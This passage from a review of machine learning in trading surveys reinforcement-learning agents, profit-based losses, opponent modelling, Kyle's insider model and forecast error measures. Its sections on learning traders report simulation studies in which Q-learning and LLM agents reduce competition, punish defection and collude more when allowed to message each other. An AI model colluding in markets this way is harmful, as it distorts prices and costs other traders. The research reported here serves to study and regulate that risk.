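*Beyond Model Capacity* (Lin, Yeh and Kao, 2026) reports an unusually thorough test of 100 agents trained on 103 Taiwanese stocks. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Every day, each agent chose 15 stocks and paid trading costs. From January 2025 to July 2026, only 29 of the 100 did better than buying equal amounts of all 103 stocks and holding them. The typical agent did no better than random 15-stock portfolios traded just as often.

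Lin and colleagues then used supervised learning to train the same network to imitate the simple rule of holding the 15 stocks that had risen most over the past 60 days. The network beat buying and holding in 25 of 32 runs. This shows that the network could represent a profitable strategy, but it isn't evidence that imitation finds such strategies, because they picked the rule knowing it worked in the test period.

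When Lin and colleagues continued training eight of these networks with PPO, the median return fell from 387% to 199%. Even on the training years, the networks did worse on the objective that PPO was supposed to improve. Exploration was part of the problem. Before any further training, the random variation that PPO adds to an agent's choices more than doubled the amount of trading but barely changed the selection of stocks. The agents incurred trading costs by exploring, but exploration could teach them nothing about prices because the market was a replay. Every return in the study is inflated because all 103 stocks survived the whole period, but Lin and colleagues used the same stocks and trading costs for all the strategies.

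### Reviews and a direct comparison

Bai and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of reinforcement learning across published studies. Their "RL premium" is the agent's Sharpe ratio minus that of the best alternative method, divided by the alternative's ratio. One study reported ratios of 0.087 for the agent and 0.012 for the alternative, which gives a premium of 6.25. Both strategies performed poorly, and the premium is large because the denominator is so small. Bai and colleagues removed the most extreme values from their analysis of portfolio studies. They found no significant difference between the two most popular families of algorithms. Most of the papers either assumed that trades always went through at the expected price or didn't discuss this.

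Hoque and colleagues' 2025 review of 167 studies found the highest premium in market making, at 0.488, followed by cryptocurrency trading at 0.375. If the premium is defined in the same way, 0.488 would mean a Sharpe ratio of about 1.49 where the best alternative had 1.0. The choice between two main families of algorithms again made no significant difference (p = 0.640). Market making's high ranking fits the argument about inventory, but the figure deserves little weight because Hoque and colleagues checked their findings on a synthetic dataset they had built to reproduce patterns in the literature, which almost guaranteed agreement.

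*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2021), a student project made public only in 2026, compared five reinforcement-learning algorithms with an LSTM forecast. Wang and Zhang used 20 very large American companies, training on data from 2000 to 2018 and testing on 2019 and 2020. The LSTM strategy bought when the forecast price was at least as high as the current price and otherwise held cash. They trained each agent once and then, in a separate test, retrained it at intervals on newer data. Beta in the table is the strategy's average percentage move for each 1% move in the S&P 500.

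| Strategy | Annual return (%) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall (%) | Beta | Sharpe ratio with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 17.0 | 1.19 | 9.6 | 0.31 | – |
| LSTM, leveraged | 34.3 | 1.19 | 19.1 | 0.61 | – |
| A2C | 20.5 | 0.82 | 31.1 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 27.9 | 1.09 | 25.3 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| DDPG | 55.5 | 1.38 | 33.5 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| TD3 | 42.0 | 1.37 | 25.2 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| SAC | 39.0 | 1.33 | 24.2 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

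All five agents earned more than the unleveraged LSTM strategy, but they also took more risk. Leverage (investing borrowed money) doubled the LSTM strategy's return without changing its Sharpe ratio. Three agents had higher Sharpe ratios than the LSTM and two did not, with differences of at most 0.37. With two years of daily data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.7, so these differences could easily be chance, even after accounting for the strategies' shared market. After retraining, DDPG's Sharpe ratio fell from the highest to below the LSTM's.

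Wang and Zhang acknowledge that they chose companies with complete histories, which favours survivors, and that they didn't report how results varied between random seeds. They also describe no trading costs. Without costs or market impact, the agents had almost no sequential problem to solve. The agents' higher returns probably came from greater exposure to a rising market, different inputs or a better rule for choosing positions, rather than from planning.

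### Training for profit directly

Advocates of reinforcement learning make a good argument that it can help even when the best position depends only on the next return. Forecasts with small errors don't always lead to profitable trades, and an agent whose reward includes profit, risk and costs avoids this mismatch. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* (2023) attributes the argument to work by John Moody and others in the 1990s, who found it difficult to account for trading costs in a system built around forecasts. Singh and colleagues call the problem a "forecasting bottleneck".

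Some results support advocates of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (2022) cites two studies in which agents beat forecasting strategies by adapting to trading costs, although in at least one of them the forecasting strategies used fixed rules that ignored costs. In *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent designed to balance return against risk still had the highest Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.5% per trade, partly because it traded little. *Foresee to Trade* (2026) combines the two approaches by training an agent to forecast which assets will do best while it learns to trade. The agent had the highest average return of the methods tested on all five portfolios, with ten seeds for each.

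However, a supervised network can also train on profit. Instead of a forecast, the network's output is the position wₜ, and the training loss is the negative of the profit after costs:

loss = −Σ (wₜ rₜ₊₁ − k|wₜ − wₜ₋₁|)

Here k is the cost per unit traded. Suppose the network moves from cash to a position of 0.5, the share rises by 2% and k is 0.1%. The profit is 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.95%. Each extra unit of position would have added 1.9% on that day, so gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network takes a larger position in similar conditions. The price history supplies every return in the formula, so the network never has to explore. A researcher can add a penalty for risk in the same way.

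*Directly Learning Stock Trading Strategies Through Profit Guided Loss Functions* (Kar, Rajakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on 50 S&P 500 stocks. Its most consistent network, a transformer called Crossformer, returned 48.6% in 2021, 51.0% in 2022 and 51.4% in 2023. The best of five reinforcement-learning agents in each year returned 43.0%, 2.8% and 41.0%. Buying and holding returned 36.1%, −20.6% and 27.8%.

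These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Kar and colleagues ran each of their own networks ten times and kept the run that did best on the validation year, but left the reinforcement-learning agents on default settings. They describe no trading costs. Autoformer, another transformer trained with the same loss, never returned more than 6%. The printed formula for their best loss squares the change in return and ignores whether the network bought or sold short, so it would give a correct bet and the opposite bet the same score. Either the code differs from the formula or the profits came from something else.

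The method is sound for a small investor, even if this test is not convincing. It is less useful for someone selling 6,000 shares into a thin market, because the price history doesn't show what each possible order would have earned.

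## Opponent modelling in markets and why it is rare

The trading agents in the previous section learned how the market as a whole responds to their orders. In opponent modelling, an agent instead builds models of particular traders to predict their actions, goals or beliefs, and chooses its own actions based on those predictions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods for building such models.

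### What an opponent model needs

Suppose a poker player has a hand that can beat only a bluff. The pot holds $100, and the opponent bets another $100. Calling the bet loses $100 if the opponent has a good hand and wins $200 if the opponent is bluffing. If the opponent bluffs one time in three, calling and folding are equally good on average. Calling earns an average of 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50 against someone who bluffs half the time, but it loses an average of $70 against someone who bluffs one time in ten, so the player should fold in that case.

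The player can estimate the bluffing rate because they play many hands against the same opponent. The player sees every bet and, after calling, the cards behind it. The payoffs are also clear, since both players want chips and one player's gain is the other's loss.

A stock exchange meets these conditions poorly. Most orders are anonymous, so a trader who sees 500 shares for sale doesn't know whether the seller is a pension fund, a market maker or someone using a phone app. Thousands of participants come and go, and even a firm that trades every day may replace its algorithm overnight.

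Traders' actions are only partly visible. An investor can sell 6,000 shares in twelve sales of 500, which look the same as sales by twelve people. Payoffs are even harder to work out. Someone who sells a share short may expect the price to fall, or may be hedging an option and willing to lose money on the shares. Unlike a poker player who loses chips on average, a trader who loses money on a share may not be making a mistake.

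Even a perfect model of one rival would usually be of little use because one rival's orders have little effect on the price. By Vasaikar's formula, an order as large as 1% of the day's volume moves the price by at most about a fourteenth of a typical day's movement.

Most traders care about the combined effect of everyone's orders, which shows up in the price. A network that forecasts returns from past prices and volumes therefore already predicts other traders' behaviour indirectly, without identifying them. Opponent modelling is rare in large part because most of the available information is about traders as a group, and an ordinary forecast can use it.

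### Inferring information from total order flow

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) shows how much a dealer can learn about a share's value from the total of traders' orders alone. The share's true value v is normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. An insider knows v and orders x shares. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the value, order a random total of u shares, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. (Negative orders are sales.) The dealer sees only the total, y = x + u, sets the price to the share's expected value given that total, and takes the other side of the trades.

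Suppose the dealer uses a linear rule, p = p₀ + λy. The insider doesn't know u in advance, but its average is zero, so the insider's expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x.

This is highest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The insider therefore orders β shares for every dollar by which the value exceeds p₀, where β = 1/(2λ). If the dealer expects this behaviour, the best estimate of v rises with each extra share of total orders by

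λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).

Solving the two equations together gives β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ).

For example, let p₀ be $100, σᵥ be $2 and σᵤ be 10,000 shares. Then β is 5,000 shares per dollar and λ is $0.10 per 1,000 shares. If the true value is $103, the insider buys 15,000 shares. If the noise traders sell 5,000, the dealer sees net purchases of 10,000. The insider's orders and the noise traders' orders vary equally widely from day to day, so the dealer's best guess is that each group bought 5,000. The insider would buy 5,000 only if the share were worth $1 more than expected, so the dealer sets the price at $101. The insider makes $2 on each of 15,000 shares, or $30,000.

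Averaged over all possible values and orders, the insider makes $10,000 a round at the noise traders' expense, and the dealer breaks even. The price incorporates half of the insider's information, in the sense that it halves the variance of the dealer's uncertainty about the value. If noise trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much and earns twice as much, while prices are no more volatile than before. (In this model, market impact is proportional to order size, unlike the square-root pattern in real data.)

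If the dealer could see which orders came from the insider, the dealer could calculate the value exactly and set the price at $103, leaving the insider no profit. Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage. Informed traders have a strong incentive to stay hidden, which makes it even harder to model individuals in anonymous markets.

The dealer needs to know how much noise trading to expect and how uncertain the asset's value is, but not who the insider is or what that person did yesterday. The pricing rule would be the same if a different insider arrived every day, so the dealer is making inferences about traders as a group rather than modelling a particular opponent.

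### When modelling a particular trader pays

Some dealers trade directly with clients whose names they know. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) describes the danger from "toxic" traders, who use better information or technology to trade just before the price moves against the market maker. A dealer can learn which clients are toxic by recording how the price moves after each client's trades.

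Suppose that 20% of new clients are informed. The price then moves in the client's favour after 80% of an informed client's trades and 50% of anyone else's. If it does so after all of a new client's first five trades, the probability that the client is informed rises from 20% to

0.2 × 0.8⁵ / (0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 72%.

The dealer can then offer this client worse prices or trade smaller amounts. As in poker, the dealer knows who the opponent is, meets them repeatedly and sees what they do.

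On an anonymous exchange, a trader may still detect a large order that someone is splitting into smaller ones. A trader who notices sales of 500 shares every ten minutes, for example, can sell ahead of the remaining slices and buy back more cheaply afterwards. Sellers can vary the size and timing of their slices to make the pattern harder to detect. The trader's model describes an order rather than a person, and it becomes useless when the order is complete.

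A fund that has to sell is more exposed, especially if others know it must. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) shows that when one large trader needs to sell, others sell as well and buy back later. In a simplified example, every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by $0.10, every 1,000 bought raise it by the same amount, and a rival knows that a fund must sell 10,000 shares.

| Trade | Price moves from | To | Average price |
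|---|---|---|---|
| Rival sells 5,000 | $100.00 | $99.50 | $99.75 |
| Fund sells 10,000 | $99.50 | $98.50 | $99.00 |
| Rival buys 5,000 | $98.50 | $99.00 | $98.75 |

The rival makes $1 a share, or $5,000, and the fund receives $5,000 less than if it had sold alone. The price also falls temporarily to $98.50, below the $99 it would have reached without the rival. If the fund does not need to sell, the rival breaks even, and if the fund buys 10,000 shares instead, the rival loses $5,000. The rival's profit comes entirely from knowing what this fund will do. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show that a trader can profit from triggering another trader's crisis, which can spread to other traders and markets.

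### Simulated markets

To study how traders react to each other, researchers often build a simulated market, where they can see every participant's orders and motives. *ABIDES* (Byrd and Hybinette, 2019) introduced a simulator in which tens of thousands of agents can send orders to an exchange. The simulator's messages are modelled on those of the American exchange NASDAQ, and researchers can set how long each message takes to arrive. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) used ABIDES to compare replays of historical data with simulations in which the other agents can react.

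*Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes two standard types of simulated trader. "Zero intelligence" agents place largely random orders within simple limits, while "heuristic belief learning" agents use recent orders to judge which prices are likely to result in a trade. Even the second type learns from orders across the market rather than modelling particular rivals.

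Spooner and Savani simulated a market maker trading against a single adversary that represents everyone else in the market. The market maker sets its buying and selling prices at each of 200 steps. The adversary controls which way the market price drifts, how often orders arrive and how sensitive those orders are to the market maker's prices, all within fixed limits. It gains whatever the market maker loses. When it controlled the drift, it learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held shares and up whenever the market maker was short.

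Training against this adversary made the market maker more cautious. In a test without the adversary, a market maker trained in the ordinary way ended with an average wealth of 67.0 units and a standard deviation of 12.0. One trained against the full adversary ended with an average of 65.1 and a standard deviation of 6.7, and quoted almost the same gap between its buying and selling prices. Most of the change came from the adversary's control of the drift. Adversaries that controlled only the arrival of orders or only the orders' sensitivity produced no improvement.

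The market maker observes only the time and its own inventory, so it has no model of the adversary. It learned a policy that is safe against a hostile market, which is useful when opponents are impossible to identify. How well the policy works in practice depends on whether the simulation includes the dangers that matter in real markets. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) adds two that the original left out: orders that arrive in clusters and trades that move the price.

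### Learning traders that come to collude

When several learning agents trade in the same market, each can adapt to the others without an explicit model of them. For example, Kyle's market could have two insiders, A and B, who both know that a $100 share is worth $103. The dealer's rule stays at a price change of $0.10 per 1,000 shares of net orders, and noise trading is at its average of zero.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
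|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 10,000 | 10,000 | $102.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cartel | 7,500 | 7,500 | $101.50 | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| A cheats | 11,250 | 7,500 | $101.88 | $12,656 | $8,438 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither insider can gain by changing only their own order. Each would earn 12.5% more if both bought less, but each would then be tempted to cheat by buying more. A cartel can last if cheating today leads to aggressive trading by the other insider tomorrow.

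Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with traders that use Q-learning. The traders couldn't communicate and didn't know whom they were playing against. Each saw only the asset's current value, previous value and previous price. They still learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition.

In markets with little noise and many investors who ignore news about the asset's value, the previous price was a good indicator of whether everyone had traded cautiously, and the traders used it in place of a model of their rivals. They stayed cautious after a moderate price movement, but after a large one they traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced everyone's profits. Overall, their profits were about 10% higher than in competition. The extra profit disappeared when Dou and colleagues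 removed the previous price from the inputs.

In noisier markets, the cause was a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An aggressive order loses heavily if noise traders buy at the same time and push up the price. The algorithm then gives aggressive orders a low value and stops trying them, so an estimate based on bad luck is never corrected. After a lucky gain, by contrast, the algorithm keeps repeating the order until its estimate comes back down. Both traders end up cautious, as they would in a cartel. When Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade aggressively for a period, the other didn't react.

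This difference matters for regulation because limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent the punishment but, Dou and colleagues warn, could worsen the learning bias. *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, because the traders had no agreement or intent. That objection is fair, especially for the learning bias, but prices in the simulation were still less informative and the market was less liquid.

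Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for a period, and compared the other trader's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders had reduced their orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet the rival didn't respond to cheating, and cheating was profitable. Traders that considered only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously. When the noise was cut to a tenth, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. Their market has no investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues also found only the learning bias when such investors were scarce.

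Similar behaviour appears in other trading tasks. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studied deep reinforcement-learning agents selling the same asset and observed punishment after one agent departed from the pattern they had learned. It also describes an earlier study in which such agents reached collusive outcomes more often when they could see past prices and their own past actions. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level.

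These experiments show that learning traders can reduce competition without being programmed to, but not that this is happening on real exchanges. In the work of Dou and colleagues, who call it a proof of concept, the traders' strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during a 6.5-hour trading day, that would take between about 3 years and 8,000 years. Firms can train agents faster in simulations, but rival firms would normally train theirs separately, whereas the agents in these experiments learned together. The learning bias might carry over to real markets more easily than punishment, because it comes from noise rather than from experience with one rival. In both cases, collusion weakened as the number of traders grew.

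### Language models as traders

Large language models (LLMs) can trade without this long training, because a prompt can describe the market and the goal. Tran and Yu tested LLMs in Kyle's market, from small open models to GPT-5.5. Models that weren't instructed to punish didn't do so, and they earned no more than the competitive profit. GPT-5.5 traded close to the Nash equilibrium. Models that didn't reason before answering barely changed their orders when noise trading increased, although the best order grows in proportion to it. As a result, the same models seemed competitive in one market and collusive in another.

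The models' text was a poor guide to their behaviour. When Tran and Yu let traders based on one small model send messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader punished cheating or threatened to. Another small model, trained with reinforcement learning, earned as much as a cartel member by ordering exactly the number given as the asset's value, and it traded the same way when it was alone in the market. Tran and Yu did not test other companies' leading models or agents with tools, so more capable traders might behave differently.

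Communication seems to matter more in other simulated markets. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied LLM sellers in a market where buyers and sellers continually post offers. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, the sellers colluded much more when they could message each other and colluded less under regulatory oversight.

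Collusion may also depend on the agents being alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two LLM agents that set prices for goods began to collude steadily after an average of 195 rounds. When a Q-learning agent replaced one of them, steady collusion never developed in ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Real markets contain many different algorithms, which should make collusion harder. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that firms using the same LLM may also make the same mistakes at the same time.

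Other researchers use LLMs to make simulated investors behave more like people. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) added LLM investors to a market of rule-based traders. In the combined market, assets close to their highest-ever price tended to have lower returns afterwards, as they do in real data. This didn't happen with rule-based traders alone. However, a simulation can match one such pattern even if its individual investors behave unrealistically. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), LLM investors with more risk-averse profiles did not consistently place smaller orders, and adding more of them did not consistently bring the simulation closer to the real market.

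Few studies have observed LLM agents trading with one another in a live market, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. Most of the evidence on whether they collude or copy each other comes from simulations, where researchers can identify every trader. On a real exchange, a single firm's records would not be enough to detect either behaviour.

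## Error measures and the forecasts a network has to beat

Papers on price forecasting often plot the network's forecast over the actual price. The two lines usually look almost identical, but a persistence forecast, which just repeats today's price, would look equally good.

If an index is at about 5,000 and typically moves by 1% a day, the persistence forecast is typically off by about 50 points. On a chart 10 centimetres tall that covers 2,500 points, that error is 2 millimetres. If the chart fits 1,000 trading days into 20 centimetres, the persistence forecast is the price line moved a fifth of a millimetre to the right.

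Correlation with the actual price can also make a weak forecast look accurate. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 50 points and the index level has one of 600 points over the whole period, the correlation between one day's price and the next is about 1 − 50² / (2 × 600²) = 0.997. In the S&P 500 test by Sitaula and Opitz, the persistence forecast had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual price, and their 24 network designs had average correlations between 0.9967 and 0.9972. The correlations are high because the index rose a long way during the test, and any forecast that stays close to yesterday's price rises with it. A chart of forecast changes against actual changes, where the persistence forecast is a flat line at zero, would be more informative.

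### What each error measure hides

The root mean squared error, or RMSE, is the square root of the mean squared error used in training:

RMSE = √(average of (actual − forecast)²)

Root mean squared error (RMSE) has the same units as the price, so it is easy to interpret, but it depends on the price level. A 1% move is 45 points when the index is at 4,500 and 60 points when it is at 6,000, so RMSEs from different periods can't be compared directly. A few large errors can also dominate it. If a forecast is off by 20 points on nine days and by 200 on the tenth, the RMSE is 66 points, and the tenth day contributes 92% of the total squared error.

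The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual price, ignores its sign and averages the results. This removes the effect of the price level, but the errors are often small enough to sound impressive. The persistence forecast in Sitaula and Opitz's test had an error of 0.817%. Someone could call that 99.2% accuracy, although the forecast doesn't indicate whether the index will rise or fall.

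Directional accuracy, or the hit rate, is the share of days on which the forecast has the right sign. *Predicting the Stock Market* (Hellström and Holmström, 1998) leaves out days when the price didn't change, which can be more than 20% of days for a typical stock. The hit rate doesn't account for the size of each move. A trader who is right on nine days when the price moves by 0.1%, and wrong on one day when it moves by 2%, has a hit rate of 90% and loses about 1.1%. A hit rate also has to be compared with that of a simple forecast, because if an index rises on 54% of days, a forecaster who always says "up" will be right 54% of the time.

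Luck alone can produce a hit rate that looks good. Hellström and Holmström note that researchers often report a hit rate of 54% as satisfactory. Over a year of 250 trading days, random guessing has a 9% chance of beating that, and if many random methods are tried, the chance that at least one will do so is far higher. A hit rate of 52% has to be sustained for about 1,700 trading days, or nearly seven years, before the chance of random guessing doing as well falls below 5%.

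Out-of-sample R² compares a forecast with a simpler one on data that the researcher didn't use to fit the model. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

where rₜ is the actual return, r̂ₜ is the model's forecast and r̄ₜ is the historical average, the mean of all returns up to the previous period. A positive value means that the model had a smaller squared error than the historical average, and a negative value means that it had a larger one.

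The four-month backtest earlier in the report had forecasts of 0.5%, 0.2%, −0.3% and 0.4%, and actual returns of 2%, −1%, −2% and 3%. The squared errors add up to 13.34. If the historical average was 0.5% throughout, its squared errors add up to 17, and R² is 1 − 13.34/17 = 21.5%. Compared with a forecast of zero, whose squared errors add up to 18, the same forecasts have an R² of 25.9%. Readers therefore can't interpret an R² unless the researcher states the comparison. R² also doesn't show when the model did well, and one unusual year can produce most of it.

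Some papers report an R² for price levels, which compares the forecast's squared errors with those from always predicting the average price over the test period. In the example of the index at 5,000, the persistence forecast would have an R² of 1 − 50²/600² = 99.3%. Nobody would use the four-year average price to forecast tomorrow's price, so beating it doesn't show that a forecast is good.

### Choosing the forecast to beat

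Forecasting that a price will stay the same is equivalent to forecasting a return of zero. The historical-average forecast adds the market's usual growth. For daily prices, the two forecasts are almost interchangeable. An index at 5,000 that grows by 0.04% a day gains about 2 points, while an ordinary day's movement is about 50 points. The squares of these numbers are 4 and 2,500, so including the growth barely changes the mean squared error.

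Growth matters more over a month. Campbell and Thompson found that the average monthly return on American shares since 1871, above the risk-free rate, was 0.108 times the standard deviation of those returns. A forecaster who knew only this average would have an R² of about 1.2% against a forecast of zero. That is higher than most of the monthly R² values Campbell and Thompson report for real predictors, so a monthly forecast of the whole market should be compared with the historical average.

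Hellström and Holmström recommend the persistence forecast for prices. Their measure, the Theil coefficient, is the model's RMSE divided by the persistence forecast's, so a value below 1 is an improvement. They also propose a version for returns, which compares the model with a forecast that tomorrow's return will equal today's. That forecast is much too easy to beat. If returns are independent and average near zero, its mean squared error is about twice that of always forecasting zero. A network that always forecast zero would therefore get a coefficient of about 0.71, which would look like a large improvement.

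Their better suggestion is to run the whole procedure on an artificial random walk. Nobody can predict a random walk, so any apparent success must come from a programming error or a weak test.

Economists have long known that the persistence forecast is hard to beat. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) describes a 1983 study in which Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared persistence with economic models of exchange rates. Persistence did better at horizons of one to twelve months, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of their inputs.

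### Testing whether two forecasts differ

One forecast can have a smaller error than another by luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this in 1995. For each day, the researcher calculates the difference between the two squared errors:

dₜ = (error of forecast A)² − (error of forecast B)²

If A is off by 50 points and B by 40, the difference in their squared errors is 2,500 − 1,600 = 900. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic from a long test will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

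If a researcher makes a five-day forecast every day, consecutive forecasts share four days, so their errors are correlated. Calculating the standard error as if they were independent would make the result look more certain than it is. *Bitcoin's Power Law* uses a common correction for this.

The test has another weakness when one forecast is a special case of the other. A regression that predicts returns from dividends becomes the historical average if the coefficient on dividends is zero. If dividends have no predictive power, the two forecasts become more alike as data accumulate, and the usual thresholds no longer apply. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, therefore generated 10,000 artificial histories with unpredictable returns and measured how large a difference chance alone would produce.

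Estimating a useless coefficient also adds noise to a forecast. Campbell and Thompson point out that the expected out-of-sample R² is slightly negative when returns are unpredictable, so an R² of exactly zero is weak evidence of predictability. But a model with an R² of zero would still have been no more accurate than the historical average.

### The Sitaula–Opitz audit

Sitaula and Opitz applied these ideas to the S&P 500, forecasting the next day's closing level from nine inputs: the latest close, three indicators calculated from past prices, and measures of expected volatility, the dollar's value, interest rates, unemployment and consumer confidence. Each network received the last five days of these inputs. They tested 12 LSTM designs and 12 simpler recurrent designs, training each 30 times from different random starting weights, for a total of 720 networks. They also fitted five linear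 regressions.

| Forecast | Average RMSE (points) | Standard deviation across runs | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – | 0.817 |
| Three-layer recurrent network | 53.97 | 0.31 | 0.837 |
| One-layer LSTM, 30 units | 54.06 | 0.56 | 0.843 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 54.41 | 0.50 | 0.847 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | – | 0.864 |
| One-layer recurrent network, 50 units | 56.27 | 0.83 | 0.881 |

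None of the 24 network designs or the linear regressions had a lower average error than the persistence forecast. The table favours the networks because it shows the design in each group that did best on the test data, except for the one-layer recurrent network, which Sitaula and Opitz picked for its stability.

A researcher could have gotten better-looking results from similar networks. Sitaula and Opitz describe three ways this happens in published papers, probably often by accident.

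Some researchers smooth the prices before training, typically by using wavelets to separate slow movements from fast ones and then removing the small fast ones. Training on smoothed prices is reasonable if the test uses real prices. But some researchers also smooth the test prices, so the network only has to predict an easier series that nobody can trade.

Suppose that a price follows a random walk with typical daily moves of 50 points, and a researcher smooths the test data by replacing each price with the average of that day's price and the prices on the days before and after. The persistence forecast's error falls from 50 points to 37, although the forecast hasn't changed. If the forecast uses today's smoothed price instead, its error falls to 29. This is also a form of leakage, because today's smoothed price already contains part of tomorrow's price. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing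 with wavelets can reduce the reported error by 10 to 20 points.

Other papers leave out the persistence forecast and compare an LSTM only with another model. In the table, the LSTM with 30 units beats the best linear regression by 0.57 points. A paper that reported only these two rows could present the difference as a success for deep learning, although both models did worse than repeating today's price.

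Researchers can also train a network many times and report only the best run. In the audit, the one-layer recurrent designs had average errors between 56.16 and 58.79 points, but the best of their 180 runs had an error of 52.99, slightly better than persistence. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that reporting the best of 10 to 30 runs typically lowers the reported error by 1 to 3 points.

Sitaula and Opitz say these practices together can turn an error of about 55 points into a reported error of about 34, which looks like an improvement of more than a third on persistence. Almost all of the change comes from smoothing, since leaving out the persistence forecast doesn't affect the network's error. The figure of 34 is an estimate, because they give no results for networks tested on smoothed prices, but the three-day average suggests it is plausible.

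They then averaged the forecasts of ten networks of the same design, which reduces the effect of random starting weights, and used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare the result with persistence. The LSTM group had an RMSE of 53.90 and a test statistic of 1.35 (p = 0.178). The group of three-layer recurrent networks had an RMSE of 53.71 and a test statistic of 1.15 (p = 0.250). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the networks failed to beat persistence, but the data don't show that they were worse.

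Persistence's mean squared error was 53.16² = 2,826. The LSTM group's was 79.5 higher, and the test statistic implies a standard error of about 59 for that difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 36 lower to 195 higher. The LSTM group's error could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1% lower to 7% higher than persistence's. Four years of daily data are enough to rule out the large improvements that some papers report, but not a very small one.

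The audit covers one index, one forecast horizon and one split between training and test data, and it doesn't include transformers. Its networks predict price levels, which rose beyond anything in the training data, and networks trained on returns might do better. Networks could therefore still forecast successfully in other settings, but a paper on daily index levels should include the persistence forecast.

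### Why a tiny R² can be valuable

An improvement of 1% or less in squared error sounds worthless, but Campbell and Thompson show that it can be worth a lot to an investor. They describe the return above the risk-free rate as

return = μ + x + ε

where μ is the long-run average, x is the part that the forecast reveals and ε is noise. R² is the share of the return's variance that comes from x, and S is the Sharpe ratio of holding shares, measured over the same period as the forecast. The investor chooses how much to hold by weighing expected return against variance, as in the earlier example of a small trader, with γ again measuring dislike of risk.

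An investor who doesn't know x always holds the same share of wealth in stocks and earns an average of S²/γ above the risk-free rate. An investor who knows x holds more when it is high and less when it is low, and earns an average of (S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)). The proportional increase is

R² / (1 − R²) × (1 + S²) / S²

With a monthly R² of 0.5% and an S² of 1.2%, the average return above the risk-free rate rises by (0.005 / 0.995) × (1.012 / 0.012) = 0.42, or 42%. If γ is 3, it rises from 0.40% to 0.57% a month.

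The increase is large because the reward for holding shares is also small compared with the monthly noise. The forecast explains only 0.5% of the variation in returns, but this should be compared with the S² of 1.2% rather than with 100%. When R² and S² are both small, the increase is roughly R² divided by S². In Campbell and Thompson's own example, which uses the ratio of ten-year average earnings to current share prices, a monthly R² of 0.43% implies an increase of about 36%.

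Part of the gain comes from taking more risk. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, the investor with γ = 3 keeps about 73% of their wealth in shares without the forecast. With the forecast, they hold about 121% when x is one standard deviation above average, which requires borrowing, and about 26% when x is one standard deviation below. The forecast increases the return by 42%, but the Sharpe ratio by only about 19%.

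The formula also assumes that the investor knows the exact relationship between the forecast and the return, that this relationship and the amount of noise never change, and that trading and borrowing cost nothing extra. Real investors must estimate the relationship from the same noisy history. When Campbell and Thompson limited the investor to holding between 0% and 150% of wealth in shares, many of the predictors still added about 0.5 percentage points a year after allowing for risk. They didn't deduct trading costs, which could reduce this gain.

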